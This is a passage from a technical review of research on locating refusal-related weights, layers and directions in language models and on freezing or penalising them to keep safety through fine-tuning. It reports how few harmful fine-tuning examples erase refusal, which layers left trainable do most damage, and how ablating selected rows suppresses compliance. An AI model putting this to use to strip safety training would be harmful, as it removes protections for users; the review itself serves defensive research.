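Chhabra and colleagues traced one such loss in the medical copy of Llama-2-7b-Chat, where layer 13's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller than in the original model. They separated the effect of the layer's own weights from the effect of its inputs and found that the loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers, with almost none due to the weights. Locating refusal at layer 13 and freezing that layer would therefore have prevented hardly any of this loss, although strengthening the signal there after the loss still helped.

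Fine-tuning can also remove a direction's effect on refusal without changing the activity along it. Suppose a later layer pushes towards refusal in proportion to 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the projection in the two-number example. If fine-tuning changes this to 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, the projection onto the old direction no longer influences the push towards refusal, but a monitor would still measure the same projection. ProCon partly guards against this by applying its penalty at every layer. In Llama-2, the light penalty reduced the ASR to 28.8% when applied to all layers and to 48.3% when applied only to the last one.

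## Whether selections agree and are specific to safety

A safety region is hard to protect if it changes with the prompts used to compute it, or if much of the model's ordinary behavior also depends on it. Audits have found signs of both problems, which seems odd because removing a selected region often destroys refusal.

### Ten datasets for each method

Li and colleagues proposed convergent identifiability as a criterion and tested it on four published methods. They count SNIP and Wanda as one method with two scores. The other three are the neuron method of Zhao and colleagues, the "safety layers" method, and NLSR, which selects weights inside LoRA's added matrices.

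For the methods that score components, they took the harmful prompts from the original study and drew nine more samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for harm. A sample had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for the neuron method and 2,000 for NLSR. Each method therefore produced ten selections per model, and the researchers measured agreement by intersection over union:

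IoU = (number of components in all ten selections) / (number of components in at least one)

For two selections, this overlap measure is the Jaccard index. The researchers then computed a utility region from Alpaca with its safety-related examples removed, subtracted that region from each of the ten selections, and measured the overlap again.

| Method | Overlap of ten selections | After subtracting the utility region |
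|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The ranges cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 9% of weights. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods pick up patterns tied to the dataset and fail to find a stable region independent of it.

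### What a ten-way overlap means

They judge these scores against an ideal of 1, which makes the agreement look worse than it is. Every score in the table, even 0.01, is far above what random selections would give. If ten selections each contained a random 1% of the weights, the probability that a given weight was in all ten would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so even in a model with seven billion weights, the selections would almost certainly have none in common. For NLSR, which selects the top 20%, random selections would score about one in ten million.

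A ten-way score also falls quickly when the selections differ a little. Suppose that ten selections of equal size share a fraction c of their members, and that each fills the rest with components that no other selection contains. Then

IoU = c / (c + 10 × (1 − c))

| Share of each selection common to all ten | IoU |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 96% | 0.71 |

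SNIP scored 0.29 for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7b-Chat, so as much as 80% of each selection could belong to a common core. But a core of only 31% would produce the same score if every weight outside it were missing from just one of the ten selections.

A score of 0.01 means that the core makes up at most about 9% of each selection, but a single unusual dataset can produce a score that low. If nine selections were identical and the tenth shared only 2% of its members with them, the score would be 0.01. A separate problem affects NLSR, which scores weights that a LoRA training run has just produced. Swapping two columns of B and the matching rows of A leaves the product BA unchanged, so two runs could learn the same update but store it at different positions in A and B.

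The lower scores after the utility subtraction are also consistent with a sizeable core. Suppose ten selections share a core of 80%, and half of this core is in the utility region but none of the other 20% of each selection is. The subtraction leaves each selection with 40 core members and 20 others for every 100 it started with, and the overlap falls from 0.29 to 0.17. SNIP's score for the top 1% fell similarly, from 0.29 to 0.18, when the researchers subtracted the top 2% for utility. This drop would be expected if the weights selected with every dataset are often general-purpose.

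Wanda's higher scores don't prove that it identifies safety-related weights more reliably. It ranks each weight by the weight's size multiplied by the size of its input, and only the input size depends on the dataset. A large weight can therefore rank high on every dataset even if it has nothing to do with refusing.

A developer may be able to easily handle disagreement at this level by protecting every weight that appears in any selection. If ten selections of 1% each have an overlap of 0.29, together they contain at most 2.8% of the weights. Protecting them all would work only if they included the weights that would be selected using an eleventh dataset.

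### Similar prompts give similar selections

Li and colleagues have some evidence that they wouldn't. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the ten datasets to the comparison one at a time, using the neuron method with utility neurons removed. When they started with the original dataset and ended with a sample from PKU-SafeRLHF, the last addition lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, so the core appeared to have stabilized. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%.

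The nine samples come from the same collection and are almost identical in average meaning, while the original dataset differs slightly. The overlap between its selection and each of the other nine selections was at least 0.10 lower than the overlap between any two of those nine. A developer who checks a selection by drawing new samples from one collection could therefore conclude too early that it is stable.

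The researchers then gave each dataset a single category of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings led to more similar selections, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. However, the five datasets gave only ten pairs to compare. For SNIP on Llama-2-7b-Chat, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in ten. The neuron method, which they tested on twelve categories, showed weak correlations of 0.12 to 0.28.

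Some of the disagreement may be an artifact of the cut-off, because in a ranking of billions of weights, a tiny change in score can move a weight across the 1% line. Li and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest that a safety region might not have a precise boundary. Checking whether the weights that enter and leave a selection sit close to the cut-off would help to test this. Separately ablating the weights that selections share and the weights that change would be more useful, because it would show whether the disagreement affects the weights that refusal needs. The researchers leave the link between overlap and safety to later work, and say their results don't refute the successes of the individual methods.

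### The band that would not stay put

The "safety layers" method needed a different test because it selects a band of consecutive layers. Its first stage looks for the layers where the gap between harmful and harmless prompts widens. Li and colleagues reproduced this stage with ten sets of harmful prompts. In each of the four models they tested, the gap began to widen at nearly the same layers for every set.

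This agreement is real, but it provides little evidence about safety training. Base models already represent harmful and harmless prompts differently, so a gap in the middle layers may only mark where any language model encodes a prompt's topic.

The second stage adjusts the edges of the band by scaling weights and counting refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so Li and colleagues counted them using keywords and a GPT-4 judge. The judge agreed well with a human rater (kappa of 0.88 to 0.98), but neither measure reproduced the original results. For Llama 2, the number of refusals differed from the original even before any scaling.

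The search was then repeated with two new sets of suspicious-sounding requests. Scaling should have its greatest effect at the upper edge of the band, but the location of the peak varied with the dataset. Peaks appeared at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3. Llama 2 also had several peaks on a single dataset, which doesn't fit the idea of one continuous band. A developer following this method could freeze very different parts of the same model depending on the dataset.

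### Stable rankings that are wrong

Eswar and colleagues show why choosing a method because its selections stay the same when the data changes can be a mistake. They compared seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row produces one number in a layer's output. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows.

Their first test concerned general language ability. They zeroed the 30% of rows that a method ranked lowest, then started again from the intact model and zeroed the 30% it ranked highest. After each removal, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. They define

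validity gap = (perplexity without the top rows) − (perplexity without the bottom rows)

A good ranking should have a large gap, because removing important rows should do a lot of damage and removing unimportant ones should do little. Both removals take out the same number of rows, so the comparison accounts for the damage that comes from losing that many rows, whichever they are.

Two of the methods trace the model's output back to parts of the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit backwards through the network according to how much each part contributed. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradients as the input increases from zero to its real value in 16 steps. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before any removal. Stability is the Jaccard index between the selection made from 8 text samples and the one made from 128.

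| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without the bottom 30% | Perplexity without the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not applicable | 762,000 | 645,000 |
| Average activity | 0.93 | 140,000 | 931,000 |
| Wanda, summed over each row | 0.98 | 360,000 | 976,000 |
| LRP | 0.63 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| IG | 0.76 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.73 | 66 | 1.5 million |

Wanda and average activity selected almost the same rows from 8 samples as from 128, but removing the rows they ranked as unimportant destroyed the model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above that is worse than guessing tokens uniformly at random. Stability doesn't show that a ranking identifies the important rows. The ranking can be stable because it depends on something that hardly changes with the data, such as the size of the weights.

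The damage from removing the bottom rows is more informative than the gap. The gap depends almost entirely on the last column, where every model is already broken and the difference between a perplexity of one million and one of eight million has little practical meaning. On Qwen3-8B, average activity had a larger gap than LRP or IG, although removing its bottom rows did far more damage. Removing the bottom rows was harmful even with the best ranking. When the 30% of rows ranked lowest by the combined method were removed from Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on eight ordinary tasks fell from 67% to 39%.

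This result doesn't directly apply to how Wei and colleagues used Wanda, because they compared single weights within a row, while Eswar and colleagues summed the scores of each row and compared rows across the whole model. The general warning still applies, since an overlap of 0.7 between ten selections may show only that the score depends little on the prompts.

### Different rows that produce refusal

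In their second test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make aligned models refuse more. They used 64 pairs of harmful and similar harmless prompts. For each prompt they measured the margin between refusal words and compliance words at the point where the answer begins, then used LRP or IG to find the rows that pushed this margin towards compliance. A row's score was

score = (rank on harmful prompts) − (rank on harmless prompts) − λ × (rank on ordinary text)

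where a high rank on prompts means a strong push towards compliance and a high rank on ordinary text means that the row matters for language in general. They zeroed the rows with the highest scores.

Random controls removed the same number of rows from each layer to test whether the choice of rows mattered, and not only the choice of layers. These controls cover one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with LRP. The last column shows the average of three random draws.

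| Harmful requests about | Rows zeroed | Refused, chosen rows | Refused, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical matters | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal matters | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The chosen rows clearly had an effect that random ones did not. The intact model refused 48.8% of the hate requests, so random removal made it refuse less. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the score is less likely than a random draw to pick rows that matter for language. The control models were tested only for refusals, and some may have been too damaged to refuse anything. This is most likely for the medical and legal requests, where a tenth of all rows were removed. A stricter control would draw random rows that matter as little for language as the chosen ones.

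The chosen rows can outperform random rows without being specific to safety. After the edits for hate and crime, the model refused 78% and 88%, respectively, of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with about 30% before. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 51% to 29% and 19%. After the medical and legal edits, it solved none of these problems. The model still answered the harmless prompts in the prompt pairs, but those pairs resemble the ones the researchers used to choose the rows.

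LRP and IG selected largely different rows. In all four models, the top 1% of their rankings had a Jaccard index of 3% to 6%, meaning the two lists shared about 6% to 11% of their members. Random lists of this length would have an index of 0.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the LRP rows were mostly in middle and late layers, while the IG rows tended to be in early ones. Both methods nevertheless made the models refuse more. IG did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest models, and each method did better in half of the comparisons on the larger ones.

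The selections also depended on the type of harm. On Qwen3-8B, the LRP selections for hate and crime had a Jaccard index of 0.445, and those for medical and legal requests had one of 0.287. No pair from different groups exceeded 0.13. These results agree with the single-category tests of SNIP and Wanda, and suggest that a developer who computes a region from requests about violence may miss much of what matters for dangerous medical advice.

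Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace", so many sets of rows are enough to produce it. Their test could not show whether any set is necessary, because the rows they zeroed favour compliance. It shows several ways to suppress compliance, but it doesn't locate the rows that produced the model's original refusals, which are the rows a developer would want to keep. Ablation gives better evidence that existing refusal has more than one source. For instance, Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from one model by ablating either of two very different sets of weights.

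### Directions that alignment training changed

Ponkshe and colleagues looked at specificity from another angle. Some defences assume that alignment training moves the weights along special directions, so that a developer could separate the harmful part of a later update from the useful part. To test this, the researchers took the difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's:

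- Δ = W_aligned − W_base
- Π = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the k leading directions of Δ
- D = the change that later fine-tuning makes to the aligned model
- ΠD = the part of this change that lies along the leading directions
- D − ΠD = the rest

Adding one part back to the aligned model shows what that part of the fine-tuning does.

The experiments used five models with one to seven billion parameters. In a control, random directions replaced the same number of leading ones. A repeat of the experiments used the update from a training run devoted only to safe answers, because a company's alignment training teaches much more than refusal.

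In their first experiment, they fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful examples. The leading directions contained about the same share of each update's squared size as random directions did, but the part of the update along the leading directions had a larger effect on behaviour. In the table, "leading" and "random" are the results of keeping only the part of the update along the leading half of the possible directions or along a random half. Harmfulness is a judge's average score from 1 to 5.

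| Model | Maths accuracy, before → after full update | Leading / random | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Leading / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 25% / 23% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% / 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 65% / 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 76% / 74% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.53 |
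| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 26% / 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.09 |

The leading directions helped both kinds of learning in every model, so they are not specific to safety. In Llama-2-7B, the leading half accounted for 52% of the rise in harmfulness and the random half for 21%, while for mathematics the figures were 60% and 50%. This doesn't fit Ponkshe and colleagues' description of the effect as equal for both. Alignment directions may be somewhat more important for harmful learning than for mathematics in this model.

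The second experiment was closer to a developer's situation. The researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, at 20% of the total, and then removed the leading directions from the resulting update. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy both fell. Removing random directions gave a similar gain in safety with a smaller loss of accuracy. General knowledge and refusals of harmless requests stayed about the same in the two models they checked, so neither a broken model nor excessive refusal explains the result.

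They next asked whether some other set of directions might be specific to safety. If so, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should change the weights along similar lines, since they affect safety in opposite ways. With the leading directions of two updates as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, they computed

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap between two sets of directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they span the same space. All pairs overlapped more than random directions would, but alignment and harmful training were never the closest pair. In the aligned models, the closest pair was usually mathematics and harmful training. These two updates start from the same model and use the same training settings, which could make them similar for reasons unrelated to content. But this can't fully explain the similarity, because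 in the models trained only for safe answers, the safety update was closest to the mathematics update.

The last experiment examined internal activity instead of weights. The researchers recorded activity for 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. In this activity, the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics, and the researchers found no separate space for harmful content.

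This is compatible with probes easily separating harmful from harmless prompts, because two groups can span the same directions and still occupy different places. In the earlier two-number example, the harmful prompts were at (5, 4) and (7, 6) and the harmless ones at (1, 3) and (3, 1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap between them is 1, yet a straight line separates them.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works. They think it shows that a given model has directions along which refusal is easy to change, but not that these directions are specific to safety or stay fixed during training. They tested only linear subspaces in small open models, with mathematics as the only useful skill. Their tests could miss a nonlinear structure, and a skill closer to safety, such as medical advice, might overlap with safety differently.

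### How a selection can matter without being unique

These audits don't contradict the ablations. Wei and colleagues removed a few directions from Llama-2-7b-Chat and stopped most of its refusals without reducing its accuracy on ordinary tasks. That experiment tested the effect on what the model could already do, while the projections tested which directions new learning uses. A model can do its existing tasks without a direction that would still help it learn mathematics.

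Redundancy and shared use can account for most of the remaining conflict. Suppose that five of a model's 1,000 weights each add 2 points towards refusing, and that the model refuses whenever the total is above 5. The intact model has 10 points. Removing any three of the five weights leaves 4 points, so the model stops refusing. Each of the ten such sets of three would pass a removal test, while removing three random weights out of the 1,000 would almost never stop refusal.

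One method might select weights 1, 2 and 3, and another weights 3, 4 and 5. Both selections would look convincing, though their Jaccard index is only 0.2. If weight 3 also supports grammar, subtracting the utility list leaves weights 1 and 2 in the first selection and 4 and 5 in the second, so they no longer overlap. Low overlap, a further fall after the subtraction, and successful ablation can therefore all occur in one model, though this example doesn't prove that real models work this way. Li and colleagues also consider that the relevant parts may change from prompt to prompt, or that other neurons may take over when a developer freezes the selected ones.

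Suppose a developer freezes weights 1, 2 and 3, which together supply 6 points. The model would still refuse if the other two weights fell to zero. But if fine-tuning pushes those two to −1 each, the total is 4 and the model complies, even though the frozen weights haven't changed.

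## Freezing or constraining the selection during fine-tuning

To find out whether protecting a selection keeps a real model safe, researchers freeze it, fine-tune the rest, and test the result. In plain gradient descent, each update changes a weight w by

Δw = −η × m × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on the new task, η is the learning rate, and m is 1 for a free weight and 0 for a frozen one. A frozen weight is the same after fine-tuning as before, but the model's behaviour can still change.

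Five groups ran the main trials. Qi, Wu and colleagues based their method, Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), on their Expected Safety Impact score. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, sorted a model's units by role and froze the safety-critical ones. The 2025 paper on "safety layers" used a procedure called SPPFT, which freezes a band of layers. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that scored highest for refusal, and Lee and colleagues froze the layers they had located by patching.

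| Trial | Frozen | Fine-tuning data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, Qi, Wu and colleagues | The 90% of weights with the highest scores | 2,000 to 4,000 maths, news or medical examples | Training a random 10% | ASR on HarmBench rose 0.1 to 1.1 points, against 8.8 to 11.4; similar task scores |
| Li and Kim | Selected units; in Llama-3 also the first 12 blocks | New tasks | No freezing | Smaller loss of safety |
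| SPPFT | A band of middle layers | Ordinary instructions or backdoor data | Full fine-tuning | Refusal largely survived |
| Wei and colleagues | 10% to 67% of weights | 10 to 100 Alpaca examples | No freezing | Some benefit after 10 examples, almost none after 50 |
| Lee and colleagues, six models | All layers up to the located one | 100 harmful examples | Freezing as many layers from the other end | Refusal fell to between 0% and 3% |
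| Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | The first 18 of 32 layers | 5 harmful and 95 ordinary examples | Freezing as many layers from the other end | Refusal stayed at 74% to 92%; most of the task learned |
| Lee and colleagues, SPPFT's bands | The published band in each of four models | 100 harmful examples | Freezing an equally wide band higher up | Refusal between 0% and 19%, about the same as the control |

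### Training only the least critical weights

SPA freezes far more than a small critical region. Qi, Wu and colleagues rank the weights by how much a typical change to each would affect safety, then train only the lowest 10%. Every run had about 1,000 updates. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where WildJailbreak is a collection of harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics:

| Measure | Original model | Random 10% trained | SPA |
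|---|---|---|---|
| News classification, accuracy | 78.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| ASR on HarmBench afterwards | 15.0% | 25.4% | 15.8% |
| ASR on WildJailbreak afterwards | 30.5% | 46.8% | 32.4% |
| School mathematics, accuracy | 71.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| ASR on HarmBench afterwards | 15.0% | 26.1% | 15.6% |
| ASR on WildJailbreak afterwards | 30.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

Across three models and three tasks, the attack success rate rose by up to 1.1 points on HarmBench and by 1.7 to 2.0 points on WildJailbreak. These increases are small, but not all are within the 1% loss of safety that Qi, Wu and colleagues describe. The models also learned the tasks as well as the controls did, so the low-scoring weights aren't simply useless.

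This is the best evidence that choosing the right weights to freeze can protect refusal during benign fine-tuning. It doesn't show that freezing a small critical region would be enough. A random 10% of the weights contains about a tenth of the most critical 1% and about a tenth of those in the middle of the ranking, and the extra erosion could come from training either group. To find out which, researchers could train a random 10% drawn only from outside the most critical tenth. If safety survived, a developer could freeze only the most critical tenth and train the rest.

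Another control trained neurons that the method of Zhao and colleagues marks as important for safety but not for general ability. Training them on a new task raised the ASR on HarmBench by 7.7 to 9.9 points, slightly less than with random weights. This is puzzling because training these neurons should have been especially harmful if they are the ones to protect. Switching off safety neurons had nearly eliminated refusal in earlier experiments, so in this case necessity for refusal seems to be a poor guide to where fine-tuning does its damage.

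A companion experiment also supports the ranking, by training the top-ranked weights instead of freezing them. Qi, Wu and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to refuse, using 100 updates on safety data. Training only the top 1% of weights lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 72.4% to 7.2%, close to the 6.0% reached by training every weight. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 61.2%. Training the high-scoring weights evidently instills refusal faster than training random ones, though random weights might catch up with longer training.

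SPA's trial had no harmful training data and no run that trained all the weights, so it is unclear how much erosion the three tasks would cause under ordinary full fine-tuning.

### Freezing selected units

Li and Kim hypothesize that safety alignment mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. If so, a few components might be enough for the task. They sort a model's units into four groups: safety-critical, utility-critical, complex (serving both safety and utility), and redundant (mattering little for either). During fine-tuning, they freeze certain safety-critical components. Separately, they use the same sorting to direct alignment training to the redundant units, so that learning to refuse does less damage to other abilities.

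Freezing reduced the loss of safety but did not stop it. NC State's press release, *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, describes the result more favorably, saying that freezing allows a model to "retain the safety characteristics of the original model". The Llama-3 result does not isolate the effect of the selected units, because Li and Kim also froze the model's first 12 blocks. They compare their method with SPPFT and with the neuron method of Zhao and colleagues, but not with freezing an equal number of random units, so some of the benefit could come simply from training fewer weights.

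Wei and colleagues tested freezing on a much larger scale. They ranked the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat by importance for refusals, froze the top ones, and fine-tuned the model on a few Alpaca examples. The table shows the ASR on plain harmful requests:

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
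| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The unusual percentages appear to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 96% of this model's weights. Freezing half of the weights in those matrices made no difference after fine-tuning on 50 examples.

A selection that large must include many weights that refusal shares with ordinary abilities, so the narrow "only for safety" definition can't explain the failure. The result is consistent with Wei and colleagues' idea that fine-tuning bypasses the original mechanism, but the experiment didn't look for a bypass. It also had no control that froze randomly chosen weights, so even the benefit after ten examples may come from slower learning with fewer free weights.

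### A hundred harmful examples

Lee and colleagues tested freezing by fine-tuning six aligned models on harmful data, using LoRA on the attention matrices. They first left all layers trainable, then froze those up to the depth where patching had restored refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, this meant freezing 18 of 32 layers.

Before training, the models explicitly refused 91% to 100% of AdvBench requests. After 100 harmful examples they refused between 0% and 3%, even with the located layers frozen. A second scorer, the safety judge Llama Guard, gave a less bleak picture. These are the shares of answers it rated unsafe, with ranges over three training runs:

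| Model | Layers frozen | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | As many frozen from the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

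The position of the frozen layers matters, though not enough to keep any of these models safe. The control is limited because two blocks that each contain at least half the layers will usually overlap. In Yi, they share 32 of their 40 layers. The comparison shows which end of the network is safer to leave trainable, but it is weaker evidence about whether the located layers themselves are special.

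When Lee and colleagues patched the fine-tuned models again, they found that the damage had moved. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal had returned from layer 15 onwards when nothing was frozen. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, it returned only at layer 27 or 28. Freezing just layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15, so the damage doesn't simply settle just above the last frozen layer. As more layers were frozen, the total weight change fell to 55% of its unrestricted value, but the average change to each unfrozen matrix grew to 157% of its unrestricted value.

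Fine-tuning can remove most refusals even when very few layers are trainable. With only the last layer trainable, refusal in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi still fell to between 0% and 11%. The two OLMo models kept more of their refusals, and OLMo-2-13B still refused 90% to 96% of requests. Training only the first four layers removed most refusals in all six models, with 50% to 95% of answers rated unsafe. This result counts against any method that protects a band of middle layers but leaves the early layers trainable.

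Lee and colleagues repeated SPPFT, one such method, with full fine-tuning on the four models for which its inventors had published bands, again using 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%. Freezing an equally wide band of higher layers gave about the same result, with slightly more refusal in Llama-2-7b-Chat. This doesn't contradict the original trial, which used ordinary instructions and backdoor data (examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a hidden trigger). But the similar result from the higher band raises the question of whether the choice of band mattered in the original trial.

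### A few harmful examples by accident

With fewer harmful examples, freezing can be a real defence. The number that breaks an unprotected model varies, so Lee and colleagues tested different amounts. The table gives the share of requests refused:

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | As many frozen from the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
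| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama and OLMo-2-7B, freezing the located layers preserved refusal almost completely and did far better than the control. In Yi, freezing either end worked. OLMo-2-13B is not included because fine-tuning on five or ten examples didn't break its refusal even without freezing. Llama's protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

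Customers rarely upload purely harmful data, so a mixed set is closer to what a fine-tuning service faces. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, some harmful and the rest ordinary instructions:

| Harmful share | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, 18 layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
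| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

At 5%, the partly frozen model also learned most of the task. Its average loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to 1.52–1.56, compared with 1.44–1.53 for the unrestricted model. A provider could reasonably use partial freezing to protect against accidental contamination, but not against someone who chooses how much harmful data to include.

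Five percent shouldn't be treated as a general safety limit. It means five harmful examples in a set of 100 but 250 in a set of 5,000, far more than the number that broke this model's protection when the data were purely harmful. The additional benign examples might dilute their effect, but testing this would require larger mixed sets. The provider also has to know where to draw the boundary. Lee and colleagues found it by first damaging a copy of each model. This is practical for a company that owns the model, but the boundary then depends on the data used to damage the copy.

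### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Refusal matching and Llama Guard give different results at 100 harmful examples because some answers contain no standard refusal phrase but Llama Guard still rates them safe. Across the six models, these made up 30% of answers with the located layers frozen and 7% without freezing.

Nearly all of these answers were fluent, with a median length of 55 words, and two thirds included an explicit legal or ethical warning. When asked to teach people cyberbullying, one model repeated the phrase as a question and then answered, "No, it's best to be respectful and kind". The model no longer used the usual wording of a refusal, but it still didn't help. Counting such an answer as a successful attack would overstate the harm, but it isn't an intact refusal either, because the model's behaviour has changed.

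Across all the experiments, the two scorers disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, and 92% of the disagreements were of this kind. When only the last layer of Qwen2.5-14B was trainable, the refusal rate was between 7% and 10%, yet Llama Guard rated at most 3% of answers unsafe. Freezing would therefore appear to have failed if measured by refusal matching, but to have worked if measured by Llama Guard.

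Wei and colleagues used refusal matching, so some of the 91% of answers counted as attacks after 50 examples may have been harmless but lacked a stock refusal phrase. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since Llama-3.1-8B gave mostly unsafe answers by either measure in Lee and colleagues' trial. However, that trial used a different model and different training data.

### Penalties instead of locks

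Freezing forces a developer to choose a cut-off. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from research on continual learning, allows every weight to move but makes movement expensive for the important ones:

total loss = task loss + (λ/2) × sum of F_i × (w_i − w_i⁰)²

Here w_i⁰ is the weight's value in the aligned model, λ sets the strength of the protection, and F_i is the weight's Fisher information, computed on examples of the old behaviour. Suppose λ is 1 and the new task pulls each of two weights with a constant force of 1. Each weight stops where the penalty pulls back equally hard, at a distance of 1/F_i from its start. A weight with an F_i of 100 moves 0.01, while one with an F_i of 0.5 moves 2. Freezing is the extreme case, with F_i infinite for the selected weights and zero for the rest.

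The Fisher information describes only small changes around the starting point, which is awkward for refusal. Imagine a weight that does nothing except shift the balance between "I" and "Sure" as the first word of an answer, raising the logit of "I" by one unit for every unit it moves. If the model gives "I" a probability p and "Sure" the rest, the weight's Fisher information is

F = p × (1 − p)

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects each weight in proportion to its Fisher information, F. When the model chooses between refusing and complying, F scales with p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing. This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure of refusing, so EWC would protect the confident refusal about 25 times less. The weaker protection makes sense for small weight changes, which hardly affect a confident choice, but a large change can still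 reverse it. Recomputing F during training would strengthen the protection as the model became less sure.

The sum also treats each weight separately. If two weights affect refusal only through their total, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves refusal unchanged, while raising both by 1 changes the total by 2. EWC penalizes both changes equally. A penalty that included interactions between weights could penalize them differently, but storing a number for every pair among seven billion weights is infeasible.

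Some methods constrain the model's behaviour but let the weights change. PACT holds the probabilities of safety tokens steady, and ProCon does the same for activity along the refusal direction. Alssum and colleagues compared continual-learning methods, including regularisation, replay of stored examples, and model merging. Dark experience replay performed best in their tests. It stores old examples with the original model's outputs and trains the new model to reproduce those outputs. Because it needs a good set of safety examples but doesn't require locating safety in the network, it is an important alternative to any method that selects weights.

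### Repair after training

A developer can also fine-tune without constraints and undo part of the change afterwards. NLSR, one of the methods in the audit by Li and colleagues, first builds a reference model with strengthened safety features. It uses this model to identify safety-critical neurons, checks which of them changed markedly during fine-tuning, and replaces those with versions from the reference. Because the other neurons keep their fine-tuned weights, performance on the customer's task should drop less than if the developer restored the whole model. But the repair depends on the selection, and Li and colleagues found almost nothing common to all ten of NLSR's selections for Mistral-7B.

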